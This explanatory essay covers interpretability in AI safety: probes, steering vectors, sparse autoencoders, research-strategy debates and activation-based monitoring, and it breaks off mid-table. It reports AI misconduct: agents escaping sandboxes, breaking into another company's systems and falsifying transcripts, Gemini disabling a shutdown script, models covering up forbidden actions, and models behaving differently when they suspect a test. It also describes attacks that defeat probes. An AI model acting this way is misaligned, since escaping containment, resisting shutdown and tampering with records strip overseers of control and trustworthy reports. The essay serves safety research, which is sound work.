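# Understanding and controlling the internal representations of AI systems: the place of this work in AI safety

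## What internal representations are, and how they are read and changed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. To make each prediction, the network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The list that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text is an *activation*. A *representation* is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as a topic, a plan, or whether a sentence is true. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't write these patterns, which form during training. This is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

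Internal representations matter for AI safety because most safety testing looks only at outputs. Two models can give the same answers on a test but reach them by different computations, one of which fails when conditions change. A model may also behave well only because something in the prompt marks the situation as a test. In either case, the activations may differ even when the text is the same. Researchers therefore read activations to learn what a model is representing, and change them to alter what it does. The basic operations use only addition and multiplication, but establishing what their results mean is much harder.

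### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work in full, and this section gives only an outline. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a large table called the embedding matrix. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

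The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens: in "the river burst its bank", it can carry something about "river" into the vector at "bank". The feed-forward block then works on the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, in the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified,

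h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the attention update and f(l) the feed-forward update. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a second table, the unembedding matrix. This yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and the process starts over.

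The running sum h is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every component takes its input from the stream through a linear map (a fixed set of weighted sums) and adds its output back through another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further, claiming that in a standard transformer, components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

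An early layer can affect a later one only through the residual stream, so researchers naturally look there for representations. Because the network builds the stream by addition, researchers can also add vectors of their own. The stream has plenty of room for them. Elhage and colleagues give its width as hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and they note that information, once added, stays until some component removes it.

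### Concepts as directions

A concept such as deception need not correspond to any single one of the several thousand numbers in an internal representation. Early researchers did find single neurons (individual units inside the network) that responded to recognisable properties of text, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. This is called polysemanticity. There is even less reason to expect each number in the residual stream to represent one concept, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

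Researchers look instead for a *direction*: a vector in activation space along which a representation grows stronger or weaker. The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed step led from male to female wherever one started. The general claim that networks represent concepts as directions now goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a compact form, in which the activation is simply the sum of one vector for each concept present:

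h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A plausible reason for this arrangement is that every component of the architecture takes its input through linear maps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) builds a theory on such constraints.

A model must represent far more concepts than the stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, networks do this by letting the directions that represent concepts overlap. In a space of thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen vectors are nearly perpendicular, so many concepts can share the space with little interference between any two. The remaining overlap still makes individual concepts hard to separate.

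The best-known tool for separating them is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds a model's activations as sums of a few of them. Researchers work out what each direction stands for only after training, from the texts on which it is active and from what happens when they strengthen it. In 2024, for example, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge. The tool's reputation has since declined somewhat. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted directions may be illusory or have no causal role, and simpler linear methods often do better on practical tasks.

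*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats and a straight line would have to separate two consecutive days, such as Sunday and Monday. Numbers in two-digit addition form a spiral in several models. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

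The weak version has ample support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could count against it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Their best example is a small model, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. A linear classifier used to read from the model's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece was only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers used a classifier to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model represented the board in different terms from those the researchers had first guessed. This is awkward for safety work, because a failed search for a dangerous concept may only mean that the searchers described the concept in the wrong terms.

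A single behavior may have several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although earlier research had described refusal as a single direction. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model couldn't do. Directions can also differ between layers and between languages (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers, and one broad study of a 28-layer model got its best results at the fifteenth. The mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern the last layer, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

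### Reading and steering

The usual way to find a direction begins with two sets of texts that resemble each other except that one contains the concept. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

This is a *difference-of-means* direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a typical case, a direction for altruism in the 28-layer model Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers collected pairs of responses, one meant to be altruistic and one not, and had another model rate each response for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged the activations over each response and took the mean difference between the altruistic responses and the others. They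 concentrated on layer 20, where the effects were most stable.

With v in hand, a *probe* is a small classifier that scores any new activation h by the dot product

score = v·h

which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe reports the concept. *Steering* uses the same vector to change the activation while the model runs:

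replace h with h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away.

A toy example with activations of two numbers shows both operations. Suppose the concept is flattery, the average activation on flattering texts is (3, 1), and the average on plain ones is (1, 0). Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). The flattering average scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and the plain average scores 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so a threshold halfway between them is 4.5. A new activation of (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6, which is above 4.5, so the probe flags it. Steering away from flattery with α = −0.5 changes the activation to (2, 2) − 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 1.5), which scores 3.5, so the probe no longer flags it.

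The score fell by 2.5 because adding αv always changes it by α times the squared length of v, as Lee and colleagues show, and here that is −0.5 × 5. The same would be true if v represented nothing meaningful. So a lower probe score after steering along the probe's own direction is not evidence that the model has stopped flattering people, which can only be determined by checking its behaviour.

A related operation removes the direction from the activation by subtracting as much of v as the activation contains. In the example, this means subtracting 6/5 of v, which leaves (−0.4, 0.8) and a score of zero. Researchers call this projection or ablation, and it is the standard way to test what a model does without a given piece of information.

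Many probes use logistic regression, which fits the weights to labelled examples instead of subtracting two means. The researcher also has to choose a layer and a position in the text, often the last token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) counts it as an advantage that simple probes need little enough compute to test many such choices, and leave the language model unchanged. The weak point is usually the training data. If the flattering texts in the training set are also longer or more formal, v will point partly towards length or formality, and the probe will flag formal letters that contain no flattery. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes this contamination to superposition combined with limited contrast data; it can occur even when the concept has its own direction.

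### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but not that the model uses that information. Similarly, the heat of a car's exhaust indicates how hard the engine is running, but cooling the exhaust will not slow the car. Lee and colleagues call the first claim representation *formation* (the information becomes linearly readable) and the second representation *use* (later computation depends on it), and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

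A probe's high accuracy may even come from the probe itself, which can memorise which words go with which label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to catch this, in which the experimenter assigns labels to words at random and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones shows little about the model's representations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) presents this check alongside another, from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, which tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. The experimenter locates a direction with a probe, deletes it from the activations, and measures how much the model's performance changes. If performance stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that direction.

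Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this reasoning to a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into features, which are directions from the autoencoder's dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings.

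The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The probe's reading changed most when they removed the features that mattered only to the probe. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a broken model.

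The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 per cent against 8.5, and they tested only one model on one task. The intervention also changed the model's answers without making it honest. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whatever the facts, and accuracy did not improve.

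*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the broader category a word belongs to can be read from the word's activation, and whether changing the direction that represents the category changes the word the model predicts. The categories could be read in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B changing the direction often had only a weak effect on the prediction.

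Interventions can also mislead. Pushing activations strongly along a direction can damage the model enough to change any behaviour, so careful experiments check that the output is still coherent and compare the effect with that of random directions. Deleting information may remove neighbouring information too. It may also fail to reveal that the model relies on the deleted information, because other components can compensate for the loss. Barez and colleagues add that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still not provide a reliable way to control the behaviour.

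Whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds matters more for steering than for monitoring. A probe that serves only as an alarm can rely on correlation alone, provided that the correlation holds in situations unlike the texts the probe was trained on. Evidence that the model uses the direction gives some reason to expect that it will. Steering depends on the model using the direction, because otherwise pushing along it has either no effect or an unintended one.

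### Representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability

Researchers were already adding directions to activations when Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the practice a name and a rationale in *Representation Engineering*. The rationale came from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by individual neurons and their connections, and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues wanted to study AI systems in the second way, working "top-down" from concepts such as honesty or power-seeking without analyzing individual neurons and connections.

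The reading procedure in "Representation Engineering" gives the model examples that vary in a concept, each placed in a question about how much of the concept it contains. The procedure records the activations, takes differences between pairs of examples, and extracts the main direction of variation among those differences, typically using between 5 and 128 examples. The paper tests this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-2-Chat 70B scored 29.9 per cent under standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. It scored 59.2 per cent when asked in words how true each answer was, and between 65.9 and 69.8 per cent when answers were chosen by a truthfulness direction, so most of the improvement did not require reading activations. For the 13-billion-parameter version, asking scored 50.3 per cent and the direction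 between 49.6 and 54.2, so reading the activations added almost nothing.

Zou and colleagues also set out four kinds of experiment, ordered from those that can prove the least to those that can prove the most. Correlation experiments test whether the direction predicts the concept. Manipulation experiments test whether strengthening or suppressing the direction changes behaviour. Termination experiments remove the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Recovery experiments remove the concept entirely, then put the direction back to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Most of their own experiments were of the first two kinds.

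Research on representation engineering grew quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 130 papers, some of which use the name activation steering or activation engineering. It describes the method as first identifying how a model represents a concept and then using that knowledge to control the model's behaviour.

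Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, tries to explain a behaviour by the parts and computations that produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes its central method, reverse engineering, as breaking the network into components, forming a hypothesis about what each does, and then testing the hypothesis. Researchers in representation engineering instead start from a concept and look for where the network represents it.

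Each approach can catch things that the other misses. Researchers who search for a concept must first have thought of it. When researchers reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), they found that it used Fourier transforms, a mathematical method for decomposing waves. A search for the carrying of digits would have missed this. But reverse engineering is slow, and Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for tracing such computations explain the choice of one token, whereas deceiving someone may take many paragraphs.

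The boundary between the two fields is not firm, since they share most of their tools and disagree about the labels. For Barez and colleagues, an analysis is mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention, so a probe does not qualify until it is paired with an intervention such as a steering experiment. Sharkey and colleagues count searching for concepts specified in advance as one of two approaches within mechanistic interpretability. Researchers also disagree about which strategy deserves more effort.

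### Five kinds of safety work

Representations bear on safety at five points in the life of an AI system.

- **Training:** developers can shape a model through its activations as well as its outputs, for example by adjusting its weights until its activations move along a chosen direction.
- **Evaluation:** testers can check before release whether good behaviour coincides with internal signs that the model has recognised a test, or whether it has hidden traits that its answers do not reveal.
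- **Oversight in use:** a probe can score activations while the model works and pass suspicious cases to a person or to another model.
- **Investigation:** after a model has misbehaved, researchers can look for the internal cause and test their explanation by intervening on it.
- **Assurance:** a developer that has to justify a release can use findings about internals in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

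## What looking inside a model is meant to add to AI safety

In all five kinds of work, developers can already use what the model writes and does as evidence. This evidence takes little effort to collect, and anyone who can use the model can collect it. It has also become richer, because current models write out a long *chain of thought*, the reasoning that comes before an answer. The case for reading activations therefore depends on whether they carry information that the text lacks, in situations where the missing information matters for safety.

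### Where behavioural evidence fails

Behavioural tests mislead when a model behaves well only while someone seems to be watching. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable.

Anthropic, which Amodei runs, encountered a version of this problem in 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (James Henry, 2026) recounts the episode from the company's own report. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit a misaligned action, meaning one its developers would not want, the model never took it. But in over 80 per cent of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. For some of these directions, the model took the misaligned action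 in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Random directions had no such effect. Anthropic doesn't conclude that the model had been scheming, and thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles. Still, the original score of zero was a poor estimate of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

Sonnet 4.5's written output mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested, but such signs can also be missing from the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a tool that translates activations into English, and found cases in which the activations of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, represented its situation as a test while its output didn't mention this.

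Agents that can edit files may also tamper with the written record. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete these transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of those it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The incident is weaker evidence against text monitoring because OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning was not running at the time, and the company believes the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

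### The argument from different points of failure

The argument for using internals as well as text has four premises:

1. Some models behave well in tests, or write harmless-looking reasoning, but would behave badly elsewhere.
2. Whatever makes such a model behave differently is present in its activations.
3. Researchers can find it there with the tools they have.
4. Tools that read activations fail in different cases from tools that read text.

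If all four are true, a developer who uses both kinds of tool will catch some faults that would have escaped the text-based one.

A model computes its output from its activations, so if it reliably acts differently in tests than in ordinary use, its activations must differ too. The difference may be one clear representation of being in a test, or hundreds of weak reactions to the wording of test prompts, which would be much harder to recognise.

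The rest of the argument is empirical. The Sonnet 4.5 episode gives some support to the claim that models can look safer in tests than they are, but it is less certain that researchers can reliably read the cause from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it compared a great many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want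 researchers to test every finding against explicit alternative explanations.

The premise about different failures does the most work, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer runs a text monitor (a model that reads another model's inputs and outputs and flags trouble) alongside a probe. The share of harmful cases that escape both is

P(both miss) = P(text monitor misses) × P(probe misses, given that the text monitor missed)

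Suppose the text monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful cases and the probe misses 30 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, only 3 per cent of harmful cases escape both. If the probe misses every case that the text monitor misses, the figure stays at 10 per cent. A mediocre probe can therefore be more useful than an excellent one if it catches more of what the text monitor misses. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, makes the same point in a passage that Henry quotes: a method with "some signal" that is "de-correlated" from the others adds value even if it misses a lot. Using both detectors can also produce more false alarms. If each flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, the pair may flag up to 2 per cent.

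There is reason to expect the failures to differ, because training acts directly on what a model writes, and an agent can choose its words or edit a log but has no comparable access to its own activations. But Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's recall, the share of true cases it catches, to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. The two methods may also miss the same kind of deception if developers build both from the same examples and those examples lack it.

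Evidence from internals is also better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability may "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". How much a failed search tells us depends on how often the search catches deceptive models. Suppose one model in five is deceptive, and a search of the activations flags 60 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. A flag then raises the probability of deception from 20 to 75 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 10. If the search flags only 10 per cent of deceptive models, the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to about 19 per cent. Measuring the true detection rate would require a supply of models already known to be deceptive, and researchers mostly have artificial ones.

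### Amodei's hope for a reliable check

If researchers understood nearly everything inside a model, a test that found no problems would be much stronger evidence that the model is safe. Amodei wants to reach that level of understanding and build an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Developers would use the scan to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment is working, as doctors do. Amodei expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

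His optimism came from two advances. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features, or candidate concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had also begun to trace *circuits*, groups of features that act on one another in steps. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce the answer Austin. To test the tools, one Anthropic team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the teams that found it had made good use of interpretability.

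Amodei also expects looking inside models to help settle the public debate about deception and power-seeking by AI. He writes that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" with deceitful thoughts in a realistic setting, so the debate rested on theory that some people find compelling and others laughable. A readable record of such thoughts would give both sides evidence to examine.

He would "bet strongly" on reaching the goal within five to ten years, but he also thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore describes a race between the two, and says Anthropic is aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By his own figures, much work remained. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of them, and the researchers had found only a small number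 of circuits, by hand.

### Doubts about reliability

The best-known reply, Nanda's (2025) *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, came within weeks. Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda expects no current line of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He is also sceptical of black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In his view, people often present interpretability as the only way forward because they judge black-box methods by a stricter standard. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several layers of defence.

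Part of Nanda's reasoning is that it is hard to prove a negative. If researchers find no mechanism for deception, they may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. One reader replied to his post that if people understand 99.9 per cent of a model, they can run only the part they understand. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A further worry was that each piece of an explanation may make sense alone while the combination does something nobody foresaw. The proposal may be sound in principle, but nobody is close to being able to use it.

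One commenter in the same discussion challenged Amodei's hope of settling the public argument, doubting that non-behavioural methods could convince other people that a model is deceptive. A vector that correlates with lying is harder to explain to a regulator than a transcript of a lie. Another reader thought that people would become suspicious if a model writing a cake recipe showed internal traces of bioengineering. That seems right, but such traces would justify investigating the model further rather than concluding that it is deceptive.

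Earlier sceptics questioned whether the work was useful at all. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went through Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected most of them. It argued that other methods would probably achieve the same goals better, especially countering deception. This claim is stronger than Nanda's, and the Sonnet 4.5 episode counts against it, because changing the model's activations exposed a problem that the ordinary test had not.

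Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to reverse engineering models but not to studying their internals. He was a senior author of the paper by Zou and colleagues that named representation engineering, which aims to detect and control properties such as honesty. In 2025 he and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that models are too complex for people to grasp a bottom-up explanation of them, and that researchers should work from the top down. In a later comment on DeepMind's change of strategy, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the field's long attachment to reverse engineering. Starting from concepts avoids the need for complete understanding, but it also gives up the guarantee that nothing has been missed, since researchers can't search for a concept they haven't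 thought of.

### DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

By 2025 the argument about near-complete understanding had become partly about sparse autoencoders, because they were the leading candidate for turning any activation into a list of readable concepts. Nanda's team at DeepMind had worked on them through much of 2024. In a March 2025 research update from that team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders could beat a simple alternative at a task that people outside the field would care about.

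The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the jailbreak worked. The researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few features from a sparse autoencoder would be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and so would work better on new kinds of prompt.

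They worked with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and found the twentieth layer the most reliable. The training set had 4,046 examples. Some harmful prompts used jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a role. Some harmless prompts contained dangerous text but only asked the model to count its words. A separate set of 3,850 examples came from other datasets. Its jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals, did not appear in the training set.

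The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could fit that data and handle new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the researchers had expected an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent.

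Smith and colleagues note that the comparison was unfair to the autoencoders in one way. The researchers had discovered from the autoencoders' features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the final comparison, and the linear probe might otherwise have learned them. They suspect that, with more time, they could have found the differences by simpler means.

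One task on one model could not settle the value of the whole method, and the team said that it would not have changed direction on this result alone. But other groups had reported similar disappointments in probing, in steering, and in making models forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers had also been judging progress by how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations from a small number of features, and later work casts doubt on this measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

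Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a reasonable defense in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that sparse autoencoders have failed at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but succeeded at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. DeepMind's experience fits this description well. The team knew it wanted to detect harmful intent, and a linear probe did that better than a sparse autoencoder, but the team had not known about the brackets.

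### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

On 1 December 2025 the team announced that it had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they learned little in six months of early work on sparse autoencoders about whether the tool would ever make activations readable. They could measure a fall in reconstruction error, but not what a lower error was useful for. They say they learned a lot from tasks with a clear result.

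Their remedy is to tie every project to a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a larger safety goal. They want researchers to ask, before starting, whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They also warn that a proxy can be misleading. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie, would score perfectly on a poor test but miss strategic deception.

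They recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail. They investigated, for example, why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

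This programme gives internals a smaller role than Amodei does. Researchers use them where text is inadequate and accept partial evidence about a particular problem. The leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision* is the steering of Sonnet 4.5, which didn't require a complete account of how the model recognises a test. It didn't require an autoencoder either, since directions from one did no better than ordinary steering vectors. The team argues that full reverse engineering remains far off and that the field had put too much effort into it, but doesn't claim that it is impossible.

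### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, the one most closely associated with the older ambition, moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside models, but over the past year had turned towards research likely to affect safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applied aims are now to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

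Lindsey begins with why this work is needed. Anthropic wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models. The team also worries that text-based monitoring will become less effective as newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude and other systems have already carried out cyber exploits against real people and organisations and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

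The two teams reached similar positions for different reasons. DeepMind relied heavily on disappointing results to explain its change, whereas Anthropic is mainly responding to demand and doesn't call the older agenda a failure. Still, Anthropic's team now devotes less of its effort to the complete understanding that Amodei's scan was supposed to depend on, and his target year of 2027 is less than a month away.

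### The objection that usefulness crowds out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to DeepMind's programme, criticises the turn to practical results. It argues that interpretability has disadvantages that black-box methods avoid, but must compete with them on the same measures. It predicts that only the interpretability work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it has taught anyone how models work. The essay cites natural language autoencoders, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Opus 4.6, as work that fully achieves neither practical results nor an understanding of models. A reader can't trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and the component that writes the explanation may describe thoughts that the model never had.

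Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader version of the objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision*. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. He sees pragmatic interpretability as part of a wider retreat in which researchers look for small reductions in risk instead of trying to solve the underlying problem. Those who replied disagreed about what has worked in the past. One argued that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, and expected such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially.

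Nanda and colleagues accept that the greatest insights may come from undirected exploration. They want some of the field to pursue it, though their own team disagrees about how much to do. Their argument is about what the next researcher should choose to work on, and they expect the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because most researchers enjoy it. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks, then checking whether the work has produced anything before deciding whether to continue. They also argue that a proxy task doesn't have to be narrow, since finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model is an objective test of understanding.

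The history of sparse autoencoders supports the pragmatists' case less than they suggest. By their own account, the wasted effort went into improving reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which turned out to mean little. This is a good argument against badly chosen measures but a weak one against research driven by curiosity. It also shows how easily a field can settle on the wrong measure. That could happen with proxy tasks too, since they are also measures, though they are more closely connected to something people want.

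Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which steered Sonnet 4.5, doesn't follow the DeepMind recipe closely. Nanda and colleagues say the group starts from an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries whatever methods are available until it understands what is happening. The group finds objective tasks useful for checking the result at the end, but not especially helpful before then. Nanda and colleagues consider the group unusually successful at this, but doubt that many of their readers could copy it.

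## Monitoring a model in use by reading its activations

Reading activations has come closer to routine use in monitoring than in any other safety task. Google already runs probes on Gemini, its family of language models, to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. Researchers can also compare probes with text monitors more directly here than in most safety work, because both classify the same conversations. In the published comparisons, the best text monitors are more accurate, the probes use thousands of times less compute, and a combination of the two often does better than either alone.

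### From a conversation to an alarm

A developer trains the probe before the model goes into use, on conversations that people or another model labelled harmful or harmless. The probe usually reads a single layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B after comparing layers on held-out examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, simply used the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

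Once the model is in use, the probe turns each conversation of n tokens into an alarm or no alarm in three steps:

sⱼ = w·hⱼ for each token j

S = one number that combines s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

alarm if σ(S + b) > τ

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the probe's learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Some probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, which lets them detect patterns that a single direction would miss. The developer decides what an alarm does, such as stopping the reply, sending the conversation to a stronger monitor or alerting a person.

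### Combining the scores of many tokens

A conversation can run to a million tokens, and the rule for combining their scores strongly affects what the probe catches. Two imaginary prompts of 1,000 tokens each illustrate this. The harmful one contains a ten-token request in which every token scores 5, and all its other tokens score −1. The harmless one contains a single alarming word that scores 5, and the rest scores −1. The alarm goes off when the combined score is above zero.

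| Rule | How it combines the scores | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
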